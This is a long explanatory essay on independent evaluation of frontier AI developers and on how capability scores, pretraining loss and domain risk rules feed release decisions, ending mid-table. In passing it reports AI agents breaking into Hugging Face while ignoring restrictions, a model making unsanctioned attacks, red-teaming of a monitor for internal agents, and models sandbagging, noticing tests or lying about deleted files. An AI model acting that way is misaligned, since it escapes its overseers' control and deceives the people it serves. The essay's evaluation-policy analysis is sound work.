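The newer approach is to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. It also said that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

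Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. Those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, including SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish.

These terms followed an argument about who would control publication. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets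 to rivals, and one proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI told Reuters that it was seeking only to redact confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A short delay may be harmless for a study of long-term trends, but it could hold back a warning about a new model until after its release.

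The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the two older arrangements:

| Question | ONR at a British nuclear site | Boeing's certification unit before 2020 | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Operators, through compulsory charges | Boeing | METR's donors, though developers supply free use of their models |
| Who appoints? | Parliament, by law | Boeing, under FAA supervision | Anthropic |
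| What can they see? | Whatever inspectors need to ask for | Most of the design work | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, with some exclusions |
| Who publishes? | ONR | Boeing and the FAA | METR, after redactions |
| Can they stop approval? | Yes | They could withhold their own approval, and the FAA could refuse a certificate | No |

Government institutes avoid some of these problems, because taxpayers fund them and developers do not choose their staff. But the UK AI Security Institute published its findings on Astra's unsanctioned attacks only after OpenAI had released the model, and the institute has no power to withdraw a model. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also began with voluntary agreements, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

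The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, as NPR reported. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story of December 2026, gives 31 December as the deadline for hiring one. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may have to start work without agreed criteria for what to check.

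### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR was already working at Anthropic under an earlier agreement when the company announced its embedded team. In an investigation published on 5 November, METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speedup came from AI, and what might slow it down. The answers are relevant to Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research.

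Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and studied internal data. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

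According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used in training, surveys in which staff estimated how much AI had sped up their work, and records that linked progress to particular employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

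METR's conclusion that the pace of progress had roughly doubled rests partly on an index that combines the results of many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on this index at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other developers might have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

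METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but was substantially uncertain about this. It found no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would slow progress within a year, although its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The published version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

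Outsiders can therefore examine METR's reasoning about the index and compare the different estimates. They cannot examine the analysis of the bottlenecks, because Anthropic removed it, and they have little with which to test the 80% figure. These two parts of the report matter most for predicting what happens next. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would give other developers a roadmap and so increase the danger METR was worried about. He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

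The first argument is serious, and it is hard to separate from the second, because a method that would help a rival go faster is also worth money to Anthropic. A second reader with no commercial interest, such as a government institute, could have judged the redactions without making the secrets public. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

Even with these redactions, METR's access gave the public new information. In August, Anthropic had published a Risk Report that said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it might plausibly have passed two overall. From the figures in the private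 version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, which nobody could have discovered from the public report alone.

Anthropic's redactions have mattered less in other assessments. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw chains of thought. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In March 2026, METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted text and assessed whether Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions were sound.

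The terms announced in October should help, because they allow only narrow redactions and let METR dispute them publicly. But even under those terms, Anthropic could probably have described most of what it removed in November as commercially sensitive.

### A sound conclusion with a poor argument

An assessor can also find that a safety argument fails even though its conclusion is probably true. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on models automating research, where Anthropic had argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe this way was very low.

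Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, the argument did not cover the possibility that a model could greatly speed up research without fully automating it.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic planned to revise its text in response, and METR published its first review together with a second one covering the expected changes, so that readers could see what the company had originally written.

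A reviewer who only had to vote yes or no would have voted yes, and the weak argument would have gone unchallenged. Anthropic might then have reused that argument for a later model that really could speed up research. Six months later, METR found such a speedup at Anthropic, although the argument it had criticised was about an earlier model.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, AI policy researcher Keller Scholl compares AI auditors to the credit-rating agencies that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid these agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency would not give a package the top rating, the bank could take it to another. The agencies had government approval, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were small compared with the business they would have lost by being strict. Scholl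 predicts that AI auditors who compete for customers will offer speed and low prices while meeting only the minimum safety rules.

He is responding to a proposal from Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom. Under this plan, the government would set safety standards and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers who took part would get some protection from lawsuits. An organisation that failed to enforce the standards could lose its licence, and Freedman hopes that competition would lead to better tests.

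A developer that both chooses and pays its auditor can keep asking auditors until one approves, much as it could repeat a test until the model passes. A public body could prevent this by assigning auditors at random. Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. Losing that competition seems acceptable, since British nuclear operators cannot choose their regulator either, and a public body could fund research into better tests separately.

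METR is in a different position because AI companies do not pay it for assessments. METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it could lose a company's cooperation without running short of money. But it would lose access to unreleased models, which it needs for much of its work. METR has acknowledged that this access, and the free computing that comes with it, encourage it to stay on good terms with developers. It has also disclosed that it shares a building with some of the developers' staff, and that some of its own people have close friends, partners or other close personal ties among those staff.

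Robin Bloomfield, one of the safety engineers behind Assurance 2.0, told NPR that some overlap is unavoidable because people with the right expertise will often have worked together. Nuclear and aviation regulators have the same problem. Disclosing such ties helps readers judge a report, and an assessor can keep people with the closest ties off a project. Business ties are easier to avoid. Accenture, whose AI business was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, also helps sell Anthropic's products to other companies. The two companies' press releases announcing the evaluation work did not mention this conflict.

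Developers also reasonably object that every outsider with access is another way for secrets to leak. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, although it believes nobody reached sensitive information. Tighter security at evaluators would address this concern better than wider redactions, because it would protect secrets without hiding evidence from readers.

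### How much six people can check

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that a small team would spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents.

Assessors of a safety case that rests on 200 pieces of evidence might have time to check only 20, chosen at random. If ten of the 200 are seriously flawed, the assessors have about a 66% chance of finding at least one of them, but if only one is flawed, the chance is 10%. A small team is therefore quite likely to notice that a developer's work is generally careless, but it will probably miss a single serious mistake in a careful case.

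Assessors can improve those odds by starting with the claims that would do the most damage if false, as ONR's inspectors do. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. If they had found none, OpenAI still could not have concluded that the monitor was safe, because two people could have missed some.

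## What a single capability score keeps and loses

A handful of assessors cannot read everything behind a long safety case, so a single number that captured what a model can do would save them a lot of time. METR relied partly on such a number when it estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. A developer might go further and release any model that scores below a set limit. That would be safe only if low-scoring models were always weak in every domain that matters.

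### Turning many tests into one number

The simplest aggregate score is an average of test results, but an average is misleading when models take different tests. A model that gets 80% on easy tests may be less able than one that gets 40% on hard ones. Developers stop running old benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) once every new model scores near 100%, so models released three years apart may have few tests in common.

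Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets around this problem in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^[−*α* × (*C* − *D*)])

Here *C* is the model's capability, which is also its score on the index, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope, *α*, sets how quickly benchmark scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

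Two real benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. For a model with a capability of 150, the formula gives:

WeirdML: 0.08 × (150 − 145.4) ≈ 0.37, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^−0.37) ≈ 59%

ARC-AGI: 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) ≈ 0.97, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^−0.97) ≈ 72%

A model that scores 140 on the index should get about 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. Scores rise more steeply with ability on ARC-AGI, so it separates models of similar ability more clearly, but only over a narrow range. A model needs about 13 more points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML.

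Epoch AI starts with only the benchmark scores and estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It can do this because models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. If models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on one, that one is probably hard. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a capability score is meaningful only in comparison with others.

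### How precise the score is

On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI published a report by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry that moved the index to a Bayesian model, which starts with a wide range of possible values for each unknown and uses the data to narrow it. Epoch AI does not assume that newer or more expensive AI models are better. It estimates how noisy each benchmark is and reports each AI model's average plausible value with a 90% credible interval. If the Bayesian model's assumptions hold, the true value has a 90% chance of lying inside that interval.

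The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch AI defines their scores as 130 and 150. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

The width of an interval matters when somebody sets a limit on the score. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5, and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with an interval of 142.6 to 147.3. If the limit were 146, both intervals would include it, so nobody could be confident whether either model was above or below it. A cautious developer would compare the limit with the top of each model's interval.

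Benchmarks also become less precise as models approach a perfect score. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on the private questions in FrontierMath's hardest tier implies a capability of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, which removes the worst cases. The uncertainty is still likely to be greatest for the most capable models until there are harder tests.

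A developer that wanted to use the index to set a limit would also have to freeze a version of it. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so adding a new benchmark can slightly move the score of a model that nobody has retested. Without a frozen version, a model could cross the limit, or drop back under it, even though its capabilities hadn't changed.

### Pretraining loss as an alternative

Pretraining loss summarises a model before anyone has trained it to do particular jobs. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that a model gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the correct tokens in a two-token text:

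loss = (−ln 0.8 − ln 0.2) / 2 ≈ (0.22 + 1.61) / 2 ≈ 0.92

Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which here is 2.5. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures. Researchers often call the loss "log-perplexity".

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's losses going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. OpenAI measures it on its own private code, which it keeps out of the training data. Pachocki links falling losses to new abilities:

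| Loss | Model | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model that OpenAI tested on open problems in mathematics | Groundbreaking results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | Unknown |

He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to pass a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He also wanted developers to agree on how to attack the safety cases for such models by the time anyone first used them.

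OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November under the names of chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed that a company should have to show that it has adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass a limit. OpenAI suggested that the requirements for the first limit should focus on whether people can monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capability rises. It left open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

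The loss would therefore determine only when a company had to make its case, which is much less than certifying that a model is safe. The decision to let the company continue would then depend on the evidence about safeguards.

### What loss leaves out

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses in his measure. Companies test on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about. It misses improvements made after pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning. Finally, some text is impossible to predict, so loss has a floor, and nobody knows where that floor is. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.6, but only a quarter if it is 0.4.

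Average losses are hard to compare partly because models can use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose a model's losses over a passage add up to 90. If the tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens, the average loss is 0.90 per token. With 120 tokens, the average is 0.75, although the model predicts the passage no better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz passes on a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

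Companies can solve this when they cooperate. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's private test data, with the same tokenizer, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring loss per byte of text, which would remove the effect of the tokenizer. People without access to the data still cannot check these figures.

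Omitting later training is more serious. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Someone tracking only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, since each company uses its own data and units.

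Kaplan's main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. He compared losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal"), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The figures for OpenAI's models are more striking:

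| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the capability index. No limit on loss alone could have stopped o3 without also stopping GPT-4.5.

Kaplan also expects developers to manipulate the measure once it becomes a limit. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people have a reason to target it. Finally, he objects that a limit on pretraining, though meant to slow dangerous progress, would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. That could make training riskier, because models may learn to chase scores or pursue unintended goals if their training tasks reward cheating.

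Instead of a single limit on loss, Kaplan wants a combination of measures:

- capability scores taken after all the training, such as the ECI;
- direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring;
- tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research;
- outside auditors who work inside the company;
- a delay before a company uses a new model internally to develop its successors.

The table supports his main objection well, though it uses one aggregate score to show the faults of another. Outsiders also cannot recalculate scores on Anthropic's index (AECI), just as they cannot recalculate OpenAI's loss. The AECI extends the *Epoch AI* index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores do not match the public ones.

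### Two models with the same average

Both summaries can also hide a difference between domains. Suppose that evaluators score two models from 0 to 100 in three domains, and that a higher score means a more dangerous ability:

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | AI research | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 95 | 45 | 60 |

If the developer requires safeguards only when the mean is above 65, both models pass without them. If it sets a limit of 70 in each domain, model A still passes, but model B does not, because its cybersecurity score exceeds the limit. No limit on the mean could stop B without also stopping A, because the two means are equal.

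The problem gets worse as the developer adds domains. A jump of 35 points in one domain raises the mean of three domains by almost 12 points, but the mean of ten by only 3.5. A developer that tests more domains and averages the scores can therefore become less likely to notice a model that is dangerous in only one of them.

Item response theory does not avoid this. Suppose that the three domains have one benchmark each, all with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. Model A's results then all imply a capability of about 154, while model B's imply 146 in biology, 179 in cybersecurity and 148 in AI research. A single capability estimate for B has to fall between these values. At 158, for example, the formula predicts that B would get 69% in cybersecurity, but it got 95%. The credible interval does not show this gap, because it measures how precisely the data determine one overall ability,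 not how much ability varies across domains.

Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low scores on its general index despite being very capable in their own fields. It compares the index to an IQ test, which is also meant to measure a broad ability useful for many tasks. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 155 on the general index and 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general score of 160. The cybersecurity index uses many benchmarks that the general index doesn't include, so a model could improve a great deal at hacking with its general score barely changing.

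Something similar may have happened with an Anthropic model built for internal use. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says that its AECI score was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of ordinary progress. He also describes a big jump on a test of whether models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, on which the earlier Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%. He guesses that Anthropic deliberately did not give the model a wide range of general skills. Anthropic still judged the model's overall advance to be smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, so the aggregate score was not simply wrong. But the ability to do AI research is one of the things Anthropic's safety policy is supposed to track, and the score gave little indication of the jump in that ability.

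### Do abilities rise together?

A single capability score would lose nothing important if every domain score rose in step with one underlying ability. Knowing that ability would then be enough to work out every domain score, and one limit could replace many. Researchers test how nearly this holds with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden factors that could explain why scores on different tests vary together. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of tests that captures the most variation between models, called the first principal component. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used this component as an intermediate step in some of their forecasts of what AI agents would be able to do.

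Early studies found a strong general factor. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that the first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation between models on standard benchmarks, and that the first three together explained about 97%. The second and third mostly reflected reasoning and programming. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that the first component explained about 75%, and that models' knowledge useful for making weapons was strongly correlated with their scores on that component.

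These shares partly reflect the choice of models. Suppose that general ability varies between all models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that each domain adds its own variation of 5. The general factor then explains:

10² / (10² + 5²) = 80% of the variation in a domain

Now compare only the leading models, whose general ability varies by just 3 points:

3² / (3² + 5²) ≈ 26%

The factor that easily separates a 2023 model from a 2026 one may be a poor guide to how two release-ready models differ. Even with the figure of 80%, and assuming a bell-shaped spread, a model in this example has about a 2% chance of scoring more than 10 points above what its general ability predicts in any given domain. Across ten independent domains, the chance that this happens at least once is about 21%.

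The newest of these studies, *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, is from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab and dates from the end of August 2026. It starts from the observation that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on difficult science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. A single index cannot reproduce this pattern, because the puzzles would have to be easier than the science questions for people and harder for models.

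The researchers therefore gave each model and each group of human test-takers four abilities instead of one, and let each benchmark draw on them in different proportions. They named the four after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Leading models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
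| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Science exams, FrontierMath, hazardous chemistry and biology | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks such as software projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Unknown, since nobody ran these tests on the leading models |

The four-ability version predicted results left out of the fit far better than the one-ability version. It led by about 1,000, with an uncertainty of 33, on the researchers' measure of predictive accuracy. The extra assumptions they added to the four-ability version improved its result on that measure by only about 107.

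This is good evidence that there is more than one ability, but weaker evidence that there are exactly four. The researchers had results for only 6% of possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores for each test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs found different sets of abilities, so the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a family of models is likely to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently. Including people in the comparison also accounts for some of the need for extra abilities, so a developer choosing between models might need fewer. But Epoch AI has found a second dimension, which it calls "Claudiness", among models alone.

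The most useful finding for release decisions is that questions about hazardous chemistry and biology grouped with ordinary science exams, so a model that improves at science will probably also know more about dangerous substances. The best model scored 81% on the chemistry questions, compared with 43% for human experts in the field. The researchers think this reflects broad recall more than an ability to do science. Long tasks depended on a different ability, and someone trying to build a weapon or break into a network would need a good deal of that too. A general index could fail to show that a model which already knew the facts had caught up on long tasks.

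Honesty follows general ability less reliably than knowledge does. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure, and found that larger models knew more facts but were no more honest. Recent figures from Anthropic look better, with automated misalignment scores improving as the pretrained models got larger. IT之家 gives scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Kaplan himself warns that the larger models are also better at noticing tests, which makes the trend hard to interpret.

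A capability score contains no information about honesty. Two models that solve the same problems get the same score, even if one of them lies about how it solved them. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its alignment test results, a decision that no limit on capability would have required.

### What an aggregate can warn of

The weakness of setting a separate limit for each domain is that somebody has to think of the domains. Pachocki argues that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when the results suddenly became groundbreaking, and it noticed because it was already testing mathematics. If the next jump comes in a field that no one tests, every domain score could stay below its limit while the loss falls sharply.

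An aggregate score can signal that such a jump is coming, but not where. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of Anthropic's public models could be read as one sudden step at Mythos with no lasting change in the pace of progress, but that adding the unreleased models makes an acceleration hard to deny. Biology and cybersecurity tests alone would not have been a natural place to look for that acceleration.

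An aggregate score is also harder to skew by choosing favourable tests. Epoch AI worries that developers report the benchmarks that make their models look good, so it runs tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards. A limit on capability reverses the incentive, because a developer that wants to avoid new safeguards needs its model to look weak. If it picks a version of one test on which the model scores 20 points lower, an average of 40 tests falls by only half a point. The average for a domain with two tests falls by 10 points, which could easily be enough to get under a limit.

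This protection has limits, because a developer can still fail to bring out a model's full abilities on all 40 tests, or a model can underperform on purpose. If the limit is set on pretraining loss, a developer could keep the loss above it and add capability through reinforcement learning.

These advantages justify using an aggregate to trigger a review. If a high score turns out to be a false alarm, the developer loses some time and money on extra testing. If a low score misses a dangerous specialist, the domain tests can still catch it, provided that the developer runs them regardless of the aggregate. A developer could start a review when any one of these things happens:

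| Trigger | Case it would catch |
|---|---|
| The pretraining loss falls below 0.70 | A base model that may have abilities nobody has tested for |
| The index, after all training, rises 5 points above the last model reviewed | A model like o3, which improved without a lower loss |
| Any domain score passes 70 | Model B, with its 95 in cybersecurity |

The limits here are only examples, but the timing of the measurements matters. The developer knows the loss before it starts reinforcement learning, so it can plan tests and tighten security before the model learns to act on its abilities. When an aggregate measure triggers the review, the reviewers also have to look beyond the usual domain tests, because the warning is about abilities that those tests do not cover. For instance, they could give experts from several fields a few weeks to explore what the model can do.

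To get a release approved, the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable in every domain, and a low aggregate score does not show that for any of them. Similarly, American nuclear regulators do not approve a change based on core damage frequency alone.

A developer might reasonably do less testing on a small general model that resembles earlier ones and has a much lower aggregate score. The same score would not justify less testing of a model trained mainly on virology papers, because a general index tends to underrate specialist models. The developer would need to check what the model was trained on before relying on the score, even to reduce testing.

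## From findings in each domain to one release decision

After testing, a developer may find that its new model is weak at biology, very good at hacking and less honest than the last one. It then has to make a single decision to release, restrict or withhold the model. Different rules for combining the findings can lead to opposite decisions.

Suppose the developer expresses a model's risk in each domain, with safeguards in place, as a percentage of the most it would accept there. The model gets 40 in biology, 50 in cybersecurity and 160 in deception, so only its deception risk is too high.

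### Four rules

The developer could take a weighted average. If biology counts for half, cybersecurity for 30% and deception for 20%, the result is:

0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 160 = 67

The model passes easily, although it is far over the limit for deception. A weighted average is a compensatory rule, so a good result in one domain can offset a bad one in another. The weights determine by how much, and here 10 points less risk in biology offsets 25 points more in deception. People choose cars this way, giving up some boot space for a lower price. But if the model deletes a customer's files and tells the customer they are safe, its low risk in biology does not help that customer.

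If the developer requires a pass in every domain, the imaginary model fails. This is a non-compensatory rule, and it works well when the limits are right and the domains have little to do with each other. Its weakness is that it ignores how many domains come close to their limits. Suppose that each limit is a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of a catastrophe. A model at 90% of the limit in 12 domains passes, with a total chance of about:

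12 × 0.9/1,000 ≈ 1.1% a year

A model at 110% of the risk limit in one domain and near zero in the rest fails, although its total risk is only about 0.11%. The developer would reject it and release the model that is ten times as dangerous. The template by Goemans and colleagues includes a side-claim about total risk that is meant to prevent this.

Requiring a pass in every domain also causes false alarms. If a safe model has a 3% chance of failing each of eight independent tests through bad luck, it has a 22% chance of failing at least one.

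Under a worst-domain rule, the developer gives each domain a risk level and treats the whole model according to the highest. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, used this rule; *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* explains that a model's score was its highest risk level in any category. The rule is simple and cautious, but it treats "high" as equally serious in every domain and does not distinguish a model rated high in one domain from one rated high in four.

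Finally, the developer can set a budget for total risk and divide it among the domains, as British regulators did for Concorde's failure conditions. With a total of 10 in 10,000 a year, it might allow 4 for biology, 3 for cybersecurity and 2 for loss of control, and reserve 1 for harms that nobody has listed. This deals with the problem of many small risks, because the chance that at least one of several harms occurs is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, even if the harms are connected. The total therefore stays within budget if every domain stays within its share.

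A budget needs a believable probability for every domain, but developers mostly have rough guesses. The guesses matter most if a developer can move one domain's unused share to another. Suppose biology seems to use only 1 in 10,000 of its 4 in 10,000, so the developer gives the other 3 to cybersecurity. If the biology estimate was four times too low, the total could reach 13 in 10,000. A developer can avoid this by fixing the shares before testing and allowing no transfers afterwards.

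### Harms that need two abilities

All four rules can miss a harm that depends on two domains at once. OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face because they were good at hacking and also willing to ignore restrictions. Suppose that a developer lets a model attempt unauthorised access in at most 1 task in 100, and succeed in at most 1 attempt in 4. Two imaginary models meet both limits:

| Model | Attempts | Success rate | Break-ins |
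|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 1 in 100 attempts | 1 in 100,000 tasks |
| D | 1 in 200 tasks | 1 in 5 attempts | 1 in 1,000 tasks |

Model D breaks in 100 times as often as model C. The developer needs a limit on break-ins themselves to catch this difference. The developer can't test every combination of abilities, because ten domains make 45 pairs, before counting groups of three. So it has to start with a harm and work out which abilities that harm requires, as aircraft engineers do with a fault tree.

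### The reactor oversight matrix

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, combines its findings about each working reactor every three months. It used to grade plants in four to seven broad categories. In *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, the Union of Concerned Scientists counts 24 areas in the newer system and considers it an improvement.

NRC's *ROP Framework* lists the system's seven "cornerstones". Four concern the reactor: events that could start an accident, systems that respond to one, barriers that hold in radioactive material, and emergency preparedness. The others are public radiation exposure, worker radiation exposure, and security. Operators report figures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and inspectors check these and add their own findings. Each result gets a colour. For an inspection finding, green means very low safety significance, white low to moderate, yellow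 substantial, and red high.

The colours determine how closely the NRC supervises the plant. NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2021) sets out five columns, simplified here:

| Column | What puts a plant there | Main response |
|---|---|---|
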